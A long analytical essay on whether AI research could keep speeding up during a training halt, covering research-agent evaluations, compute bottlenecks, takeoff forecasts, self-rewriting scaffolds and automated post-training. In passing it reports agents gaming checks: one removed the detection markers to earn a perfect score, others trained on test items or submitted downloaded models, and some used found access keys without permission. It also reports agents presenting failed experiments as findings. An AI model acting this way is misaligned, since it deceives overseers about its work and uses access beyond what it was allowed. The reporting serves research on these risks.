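OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

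All these measurements come from companies with an interest in the answer, or from tasks with a clear definition of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a harder task, which was to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They asked researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

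One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate GPU credit, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave no hints about promising approaches.

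The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the test that they would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But the human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were similar to the human researchers'. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

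Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach, although they gave specific reasons for rejecting the papers, and the agents raised many of the same points in their final reviews of their own work. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, and a halt today would freeze those newer models, which nobody has tested in this way.

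Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that a program can check. Agents are already good at improving such scores. If that makes up most of what laboratories do, frozen agents could still achieve a great deal. If progress depends more on choosing the right questions and recognising dead ends, people would remain the bottleneck throughout a halt that began now.

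Neither the doubling at Anthropic nor the growing share of AI-led work shows that the loop sustains itself. A company could use AI to double its pace of work and then stay at that pace. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain the loop, and METR's later figures do not replace their estimate.

### More copies and faster copies

A company can expand a workforce of frozen AI researchers in three ways. It can buy more chips. During an inference-only halt, it can also run AI researchers on the chips it used to need for training and experiments. Third, it can fit more copies on the same chips, for example by writing faster code or by storing calculations that many copies share. Frozen AI researchers can work on these improvements themselves and benefit from them immediately. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one,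 also lets more copies run on the same chips, but an inference-only halt would forbid it.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers one set of estimates of how much the extra copies would add. It estimates, partly from interviews and surveys, how research effort responds to more of each input. Research effort here means the rate at which a laboratory would make discoveries if they did not get harder to find.

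| Change in input | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 10 times the computing for experiments | about 2.5 times |
| 100 times the people writing code in parallel | about 2 times |
| Any increase in coding labour alone | at most 15 times |

By this estimate, running more copies of an AI researcher would add little. A laboratory would need 100 times as many coders to double its research effort, whereas less than six times as much computing for experiments would have the same effect. The model doesn't separately estimate the effect of adding people who choose and interpret experiments. One of its developers expects that effect to be fairly small, because the quality of researchers matters much more than their number. To allow for it, the developer estimates that 100 times the total labour would triple research effort rather than double it.

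Suppose a company's stock of chips triples each year, roughly the current growth rate of computing for experiments, and the computing needed to run a frozen model falls by two-thirds each year, an invented figure. The company could then run nine times as many copies after one year and 81 times as many after two. If the estimate for human labour also holds for AI copies, research effort would be about 1.7 times as high after one year and 2.9 times as high after two. That is a substantial gain, but it takes an enormous increase in the workforce, and discoveries would keep getting harder to make.

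Faster copies should be more useful than additional ones. A hundred researchers can duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, whereas one researcher thinking a hundred times as fast can do the steps in order. But even the faster researcher has to wait for experiments. In the study of personas, the agent's final test took nine hours on three GPUs. An agent that planned the test ten times as fast would have saved some time before and after it, but the test would still have taken nine hours.

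The shadow evaluations give another reason to doubt that quantity can make up for a lack of ability. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. More time and money would not have helped the same model unless it also used them differently.

Many independent attempts might help more than one long attempt. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of producing an important result, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Somebody would then have to find it among the other papers. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used might be able to do this, since they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it recognises good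 research or rejects everything.

A reliable AI reviewer would considerably change how much AI researchers could achieve. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a laboratory could use one to train better AI researchers through reinforcement learning. During an inference-only halt, the laboratory could use the reviewer only to choose the best of many attempts, which would improve the results without making later attempts any better. A pre-training halt would allow both uses.

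### Can more researchers make up for too little computing?

The value of extra copies depends on how easily research labour can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a laboratory with enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research, however much the laboratory has of the other. A common formula for research effort is

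$$R = \left(wL^{\rho} + (1-w)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$L$ is research labour and $K$ is computing for experiments, both as multiples of today's level. The weight of labour is $w$. When $\sigma$ equals 1, the formula becomes $R = L^{w}K^{1-w}$. In the following table, computing stays at today's level and $w$ is 0.5. All values are illustrative.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
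|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |

A fairly small change in $\sigma$ determines whether a frozen workforce can keep speeding up research as it grows or soon runs out of useful things to do. The AI Futures limit of 15 times implies that coding labour is in the second situation.

The evidence on $\sigma$ is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from the history of four AI laboratories, using two versions of the formula. Labour replaced computing easily in one version but hardly at all in the other, which allows for experiments needing more computing as the best models grow.

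The choice between the two versions depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, clever researchers can learn a lot with little computing, and they can run more experiments on the same chips as training becomes more efficient. If many ideas work only at large scale, or stop working there, useful experiments need more computing as the best models grow. Researchers can also save computing by choosing better experiments, but this takes judgement. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked that judgement and saved computing by running tests too small to support their conclusions.

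METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic also removed the details from the public version. The finding is about a company that can buy more chips and train whatever it likes, so it does not show what would happen to frozen researchers who lost most of their experiments.

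If ten times the computing raises research effort 2.5-fold, as the AI Futures estimates imply, then losing nine-tenths of it in that case should cut research effort to roughly 40 per cent. That loss is larger than the gain from today's AI, which on METR's figures makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the number of copies grew as assumed earlier, research effort would take about 21 months to return to its pre-halt level, or about three and a half years if only the number of chips grew and running costs stayed the same. The company could recover sooner by running copies on the chips that the cancelled experiments had used. But the loss could also be much larger, because a strict halt might remove more than nine-tenths of the experiments, and estimates based on small changes may not hold for such a large one.

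A halt could instead leave experiments alone. If a company's total computing then triples each year and the company keeps the same split, both the number of copies and the computing for experiments triple. On the same estimates, research effort doubles every year even though the AI researchers never become more able, and most of that growth comes from the extra computing for experiments. The size of the first-order gain therefore depends heavily on whether the halt also restricts small training runs.

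### What happens when computing stops growing

Some forecasts estimate what would happen to AI progress if computing power stopped growing. Such a freeze differs from a training halt, because laboratories could still train new models on the chips they had, and those models could do the next round of research. But the forecasts help show how much of today's progress depends on research and how much on growth in computing power.

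The simplest calculation ignores AI researchers altogether. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose also that software improves only through experiments and gets harder to improve as it advances. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate $g$, then in the long run effective compute grows at

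$$g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\lambda$ now measures how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, and $\beta$ how fast improvements get harder to find. Halving the growth of computing would eventually halve the growth of capability, and ending it would bring progress almost to a standstill. The history of OpenAI is consistent with this picture. Between 2018 and 2025, the computing it spent on research and training grew roughly exponentially, and so did the length of the tasks its models could complete. But two quantities that rise steadily together do not show that one causes the other, and the calculation leaves no room for AI to do the research.

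The AI Futures Model does allow for this possibility. One of its developers ran the model with computing growth stopped at different dates, using the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The first milestone in the model is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than the best people.

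| When computing stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It does not stop | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Stopping the growth of computing at the start of 2027 makes the wait for the automated coder about four times as long. In the developer's simplified explanation, about half of current progress comes directly from larger training runs, and that half disappears when computing stops growing. The other half comes from better software. Growth in experiment compute supplies about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, so research effort would grow only about 30 per cent as fast without it. Software progress slows gradually, because the laboratory keeps the computing it already has. Averaged over the first 12 years, software progress runs at about half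 its usual speed, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its original pace.

This explanation leaves out automation, which could change the result in either direction. AI coders would add research labour and make the slowdown smaller, but more labour on the same chips would also worsen the shortage of experiments. The developer thinks these effects roughly cancel out over the period in question.

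The delay is much shorter if computing stops growing in 2029, because the laboratory already has most of the computing and software it needs for the automated coder by then. Reaching the automated coder from that point takes about 2.2 years instead of 1.2. The later step to superintelligence still takes three times as long as without the stop.

The dates in the table are less reliable than the comparison between them. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a stop at the start of 2029 would come too late to delay that milestone.

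In the simulation, better software keeps producing better models, which add to the laboratory's research effort. A training halt would be harsher because it would cut that connection, so the simulated delays cannot be read as the effect of a halt. But a halt would be milder in another respect, because a company could keep adding copies of its frozen researchers and, under the two weaker forms of halt, more computing for experiments.

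The date matters even more for a training halt than for a stop in computing growth, because a halt fixes the AI researchers' ability as well as slowing their progress. A halt at the start of 2027 would probably freeze agents that can do most of the engineering but still need people to tell them which results are worth pursuing. If Kokotajlo's newer forecast is right, agents frozen in 2029 could replace a company's entire engineering staff, and the company could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

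## Can a frozen model become a better researcher through its scaffold?

The estimates so far hold each AI researcher's ability constant during a halt. But even an inference-only halt freezes only the model's weights. A model that programs well can still rewrite its scaffold, which is code and text. If ability depends on the whole system, the system can become a better researcher while its weights stay the same.

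The possibility of improving a frozen model's scaffold is the most serious objection to the argument, because all three forms of halt permit changes to scaffolds. But these changes keep the loop going only if they make the AI better at research and the improved AI is then better at finding the next change. If only the first happens, the laboratory gets a useful gain that doesn't lead to further gains.

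Scaffolds are already known to make models more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as various improvements made after training. Most were equivalent to using more than 5 times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times. But people designed those improvements, and some involved fine-tuning, so the estimates don't measure how much a frozen model could gain from improvements it designed itself.

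### How an agent rewrites its own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the changed version scores better.

The program starts with a simple coding agent built on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. It favours high scorers with few descendants, but every agent has some chance. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes a request, as if to a programmer, for one general improvement. The parent then makes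 that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it passes the first set, and another 140 if it is among the best so far. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

One early change let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file, and many later agents descended from that version. Other changes made the agent try a task several times and use another model to choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the final agent scored worse than their own parents, so a program that always discarded the weaker version would not have produced the final agent.

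*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to work closer to AI research. Its system, AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives some code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a small model that the code trains. It proposes and runs new versions of the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the rewrite only if it scores higher than the best version so far on data that the inner agent never sees.

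| Run | Frozen models | Rounds | Time and cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench (repairing existing software) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 2 weeks, about $22,000 | 20% to 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for rewriting, o3-mini for the exercises | 80 | about $5 per 60 exercises, against $350 for SWE-bench | 14% to 38% |
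| Srikanth and colleagues, three kinds of AI research task | Claude Opus 4.7 for rewriting, Gemini 3 Flash for the tasks | 99 | 8 days | 0.703 to 0.778 |

The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2 per cent.

The third row is the most relevant to a halt, though its gain looks small. Every version of the agent had the same budget, so none could score higher by spending more, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' run the better agents tended to cost more to operate. The final AIDE² agent also passed 0.749, the score of a commercial research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The system accepted seven of the 99 rewrites. In two further runs, it accepted two and four.

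### Better at the task, or better at improving?

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural if a change made in one round controls how a later round works. It is effective if the change leads to better successors, given comparable budgets and an independent assessment. An agent that edits its own code is structurally recursive by construction, but the loop that a halt is supposed to break needs effective recursion.

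To detect it, one has to score the improver separately from what it produces. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) does this for skills, which are written procedures that an agent follows. If an improving procedure $m$ starts from a skill $s$ and turns it into $s^{\star}(m)$, its score is the gain in performance $S$ on a set of tasks:

$$g(m) = S(s^{\star}(m)) - S(s)$$

The average over many starting skills measures how good $m$ is at improving them. The system then applies $m$ to itself and looks for a version with a higher average. An agent can do well on ordinary tasks and badly on this measure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants.

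Zhang and colleagues came close to such a test. They repeated their experiment with the original agent making every change, so the agents improved but the improver did not. This version reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 50 per cent for the full system, and 28 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 38. Nearly two-thirds of the SWE-bench gain therefore did not need recursion. Recursion may explain the rest, since the fixed improver's gains tapered off early and only a third of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with half in the full system.

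There are reasons for caution about that remainder. The full run cost more than twice as much as the one with the fixed improver. When Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite themselves but always chose the current best as the parent, the score was 39.7 per cent, hardly better than without self-rewriting. So the advantage appeared only with a particular way of choosing parents, which people had designed and the agents could not change. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) explains that once the two runs in such a comparison diverge, their improvers work on different agents, so a better final score does not prove that a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point.

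In the main eight-day run of AIDE², Weco's human-designed agent proposed all 99 rewrites, although the paper's title describes the work as recursive. The rise from 0.703 to 0.778 is therefore a first-order gain, made by an improver that never changed. Srikanth and colleagues tested recursion separately, in what they call an ignition test. In three independent runs, the best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting for 50 more. In three other runs, the human-designed agent did the rewriting from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one.

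The evolved agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-designed one took about 40. That difference would matter a great deal if it were real, but with three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. The test also had no runs in which the original agent did the rewriting, so the evolved agent may well be a much better improver than its ancestor and still only match the human-designed one. For a laboratory under a halt, however, the human-designed agent is the right comparison, because the laboratory would already have it.

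The clearest positive result comes from an older system called STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, a small program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then receives its own code as input. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that the self-improved version was a better improver than the original when both ran on GPT-4, but not when they ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance fell from one round to the next with the weaker models. The same scaffold loop can therefore improve or worsen performance, depending on the frozen model it uses.

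Newer systems can edit more of the process by which they improve. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the part of the agent that proposes changes can also change itself. While pursuing better scores on tasks such as grading Olympiad-level mathematics, the agents developed new ways of improving themselves that nobody had asked for. This shows that a frozen model can alter its own method of improvement. Measuring how much faster the altered method works would require a comparison like the ignition test.

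### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers in July 2026 and separated bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external test, so its progress is measurable and eventually converges. An open-ended system also changes the test, or the method it uses to improve, so it has no fixed target to converge on. Nearly all the papers study bounded systems. In most work on scaffolds, one sandboxed component changes, and the change is kept or discarded based on a fixed benchmark.

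Systems that look fully self-referential usually also keep something fixed. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen model rewrites its scaffold and the procedure for rewriting it, but the outermost layer stays as people wrote it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets GPT-5.6 Sol edit all the agent's source code, while a fixed interface calls the model, executes its commands and records what happens.

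Bounded improvement could still be harmful during a halt. When an agent has exhausted one benchmark, people can write a harder one, and a series of bounded loops could improve a scaffold a great deal. But these benchmarks leave out some of the skills research needs. AIDE² improves code that already has a score. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at choosing what to try and recognising when a study was too weak, and nobody has a reliable automatic score for those skills. Open-ended improvement would have to produce one. Chen and colleagues describe an early attempt, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its agents and their evaluators together. An evaluator that changes along with the agent can also become less strict, so somebody would still have to check it against real-world results.

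### Where the gains run out

Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from different stages of their run on four benchmarks not used in the search. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
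| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains carry over to new problems, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. But nearly all of them came by step 47, and only the contest score rose clearly afterwards. On research code, the category closest to a laboratory's work, the final agent only matches what engineers had already built. The six ignition runs, which added another 50 steps each, ended on average within 0.004 of the main run's final grade. The evidence covers only one model and one set of tasks, but the scaffold appears to be approaching the limit of what it can get from Gemini 3 Flash.

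*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* shows that some such limit must exist. Let $V$ be the agent's performance, $z_0$ the starting agent and $\eta_t$ the expected gain in round $t$. If performance can never exceed a ceiling $B$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le B - \mathbb{E}[V(z_0)]$$

For a frozen model, the ceiling $B$ is the best performance any scaffold could get from its weights. The total gain cannot exceed the distance from the starting performance to $B$, so the gain per round must eventually shrink toward zero. Running many copies under different scaffolds does not remove this ceiling.

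The theorem is sound but doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. A scaffold can contain any program, including a theorem prover or a simulator that does things the model could never do alone, so the best possible scaffold may be far better than anything yet built. The gains also don't have to shrink from the start. In one worked example, an agent writes a script that tests pieces of code in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. It can then check kinds of repair it couldn't check before, which puts more improvements within reach even though the model hasn't changed. The theorem is as compatible with many years of large gains as with a few weeks of modest ones.

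People who build these systems seem to expect the limit on scaffold improvements to matter in practice. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its scaffold until the changes stop helping and then trains the model's weights. An inference-only halt would make that training illegal.

Some measured gains are also smaller than they look. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared original and evolved agents over repeated trials and found that the evolved agents solved some tasks the originals had failed, but failed some the originals had solved. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a system learns mainly from its failures, fixing a failed task does not guarantee that it will still solve the tasks it solved before. A laboratory could keep both versions and use the better one for each problem, provided it can tell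 in advance which one that is.

Extra computing accounts for another part of the gains. An agent that makes five attempts and picks the best will usually beat an agent that makes one, however good its scaffold. *Dalek* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) that compared automatic scaffold evolution with running the original agent for longer, giving both the same feedback and computing. Scaffold evolution did not consistently beat the longer runs, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use more computing when a model answers. The best result was 7.1 percentage points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but it took about 20 times the computing.

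Memory should be especially valuable to a researcher with frozen weights, because it is the only place where experience can accumulate. The evidence is mixed here too. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable improvement. Several newer systems try to close that gap by testing and revising each skill before storing it. AIDE² improved partly by replacing the full history of attempts, which the starting agent put into every prompt, with a short summary and a few recurring error messages. This made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the four benchmarks and left room for more attempts.

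The benefit of a scaffold varies widely when a different model is put inside it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, Zhang and colleagues' evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, where o3-mini had done the exercises during the search, the evolved scaffold gave two Claude models only about one extra point. Some changes probably fix a weakness that one model has and another lacks. In Srikanth and colleagues' ALE-Bench tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, ahead of the much stronger Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,796 with the original. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 showed no clear gain from the better scaffold. If strong models generally need less help, gains measured on cheap models will overstate how much scaffolds could improve a laboratory's best model during a halt.

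An agent that optimises a score may also find a way to cheat. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop a model from inventing the results of tools it had never used, which they detected through special markers in the agent's records. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers. The agents cheated more often when they could see the code that checked them, so hiding that code helps. AIDE² gives a more encouraging result. On a separate set of tasks about speeding up code for AI chips, the share of cases in which the agent's apparent speed-up largely vanished or the code crashed in real use fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run, although nobody had selected for this. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script, though the same ability would presumably let it tamper with one.

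### One model, two scaffolds

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an evolved scaffold (the software around the model) raised the SWE-bench score by about 40 percentage points with no change to the weights. A regulator that tested a model in only one scaffold on the first day of a halt could badly underestimate what the model can do.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about research. A model that loses track of what it saw earlier can fail an entire environment, even if it reasons well at each step. Better context management fixes that one problem and lets the model use ability its weights already contained. Research has many other obstacles. An environment responds to every action, but a research project may give no clear sign for weeks that its main idea is bad. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with a different model, using the scaffold built by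 that model's developer, nearly all the failures of judgement recurred. Astra's result shows how much a scaffold can matter, but people at OpenAI designed the features that helped, so it doesn't show that a frozen model could have found the same improvement.

### What years of elicitation might find

Some people who study AI risk take the objection further and argue that nobody can set an upper limit on what today's models could do after a serious effort at elicitation. One such claim might be that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computing used to pre-train today's best models, could get those models to do 95 per cent of current AI research tasks. Most experts would probably call this false, but it is hard to see how they would prove it.

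The direct way to find out how much a scaffold can improve a frozen model would be to spend years trying everything on one model. Developers don't do this because a better model arrives within months and makes the effort worthless. They replace their base models roughly once a year or faster, and the tasks they care about also change every couple of years, from conversation in 2023 to long programming jobs in 2026. The last model researchers explored thoroughly was BERT, a language model from 2018, and before that it was ResNet-50, an image model from 2015. Thousands of people worked with each of them for years. A training halt would bring those conditions back, because no better model would arrive to replace the current one.

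A halt would also redirect effort toward scaffolds. Chip-makers turned to multi-core processors when shrinking transistors no longer made a single core much faster. AI laboratories may likewise have neglected good ideas about scaffolds because training brought larger gains. On this view, current models could plausibly automate almost all of today's AI research without new pre-training, if enough independent teams had a few years to work on it.

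One reply is that the claim is easier to test than it sounds. Whether models can do 95 per cent of tasks depends largely on what counts as a task, and on a generous definition that may already be within reach. For the stronger claim, that AI research can be almost fully automated, trends in what models achieve and a determined attempt to draw out their abilities would give a fairly good idea of the answer, though not a proof. Another reply is that chips kept improving because companies kept spending more on research, so a government that restricted the inputs to AI research might stop much of the progress, however many ideas remained. But spending on chip research grew far more slowly than chip performance.

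The lack of a known upper limit on the ability hidden in a model is no reason to think the amount is large. AIDE² found most of its gains in the first half of its run. But the self-rewriting agents are only a small sample of the search described in the argument. They ran for days or weeks on the budget of a small research project, while a halt would give thousands of people years to search.

The larger problem with applying the argument to an inference-only halt is that much of it depends on changing weights. Researchers explored BERT and ResNet-50 mainly by fine-tuning them for one task after another. Reasoning models, the biggest surprise in recent elicitation, arrived in late 2024 and came from reinforcement learning. A pre-training halt would allow both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but an inference-only halt forbids them. Researchers could still use prompting, scaffolds, memory,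 longer running and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs without changing its weights. The imagined team could still spend its computing budget, but only on running models. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a halt that stops only pre-training, but a considerably weaker one to a halt that freezes every weight.

### How much reaches the researchers

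These results bear on the feedback share φ, the extent to which software progress reaches the AI researchers during a halt. Its average over any period is the number of times the researchers' productivity doubles divided by the number of times software doubles. Suppose software doubles five times during an inference-only halt, counting discoveries that nobody may use yet. Then φ averages 0.2 if better scaffolds make the frozen researchers twice as productive over that time, and 0.6 if they make them eight times as productive. Scaffolds would have to make them about 18 times as productive for φ to average 0.83, the threshold for acceleration on Davidson and Houlden's median estimate.

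No experiment has measured this quantity, because benchmark scores do not convert into research productivity, but an 18-fold gain looks far beyond anything the self-rewriting agents have shown. If scaffolds gave an eightfold gain and then nothing more, the average would fall from 0.6 after five doublings to 0.3 after ten. The value is therefore probably well above zero during the first months, but well below the threshold once the early improvements are in place.

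A laboratory could raise φ by abandoning research on training and working only on what its frozen researchers can use, so that almost every discovery would reach them. But all progress would then have to come from improving scaffolds and running the model more efficiently, where the ceiling would make each improvement harder to find than the last. This strategy raises both φ and β in the growth equation, and the results so far do not show which would rise more.

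The answer probably also depends on which model the halt freezes. STOP improved its own improver with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 for its rewriting. Several stronger models have since been released, but nobody has published an ignition test with one. A later halt might therefore freeze a model that is also better at rebuilding its own scaffold.

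## Can smaller permitted training runs keep the loop going?

If a halt allows only inference, AIs that do research can improve little except the software around them. But most proposed halts stop only the largest training runs, so a laboratory could still change the weights of the AI that does its research. The laboratory could post-train a strong model it already has, or pre-train a new one small enough to stay within the limit.

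Post-training starts from the laboratory's best model, so any gain in research ability is immediately useful. But nobody knows how much more an old base model can gain. A new small model starts far behind the AI that trains it, and adds nothing to the loop until better methods make it a better researcher than that AI.

### Post-training an existing model

Agents can automate much of post-training because each trial takes little compute and a program can score the result. The base model has already learned much about language, the world and programming, so a trial only has to change how the model uses that knowledge.

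*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this work without people. Each agent got a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. It got no data, starter code or advice. The study covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, and renting the chip cost at most about $30 per combination.

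In one trial, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a base model from Google to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried at the start. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, filtered out any that matched the test, and began a training run that was far too long. The run timed out, and the agent lost nearly six hours. It then cut the data to a tenth, trained again, found a missing file, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. The final model solved 37 per cent of the problems, and running the agent cost $4.62.

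| Who prepared the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models, asked directly) | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 | 17.1 |
| Nobody (base models, shown a few worked examples) | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

The agents improved quickly from one release to the next, but the best one scored only about five points above the row for worked examples, where base models get a few examples in the prompt and no training. A base model often fails because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and the examples correct much of that. The best agent's largest gain was in function calling, where a model must write an exact command for another program. The average score there rose from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent. The agent's models scored only 5 per cent on competition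 mathematics and did about as well as random guessing on graduate-level science questions.

AI agents sometimes beat a model's developers at tuning it for one narrow task. One agent raised a Google model's score on function calling to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Google had tuned its version for many uses, whereas the agent tuned for only one. A narrow gain would be enough to keep the self-improvement loop going if the task were research.

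*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes post-training Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to build machine-learning systems. The developers assembled 5,758 tasks, each with a program that scores the result. The model practised drafting a program, improving it, debugging it and combining two programs into one. It learned first from examples of successful work and then through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how well its programs performed when run. On a new task, a search program repeatedly applies the same four operations.

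The developers tested the model on past machine-learning competitions, giving it 12 hours on one consumer graphics card for each. With the same search program, the share of attempts that would have earned a medal rose from 39 per cent for the original model to 61 per cent for the trained one. A better search program raised it to 71 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding scaffold. On a separate benchmark, training raised the share of tasks on which the model matched the best known result from 50 to 70 per cent.

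Here the model's weights became better at a kind of AI research. A halt that allowed only inference would prevent this, but a halt on pre-training would not. This is still only one turn of the loop, and the developers present their work as a step towards recursive self-improvement. A direct test would have the original model and the trained one each design the next round of training, then compare the results.

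Both projects also depend on automatic scores, which nobody yet has for research judgement. Agents cheat on the scores that do exist. In Rank and colleagues' trials, some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A second AI model checked for cheating, and any run it caught received only the base model's score. Cheating would be harder to catch with a target as vague as judgement.

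Trials also cost more as the model grows. If the cost rises in proportion to active parameters, repeating a ten-hour trial on a model with 100 billion active parameters instead of 4 billion would take about 250 chip-hours. That is still less than $1,000 at the same rental price, so a large laboratory could afford thousands of trials.

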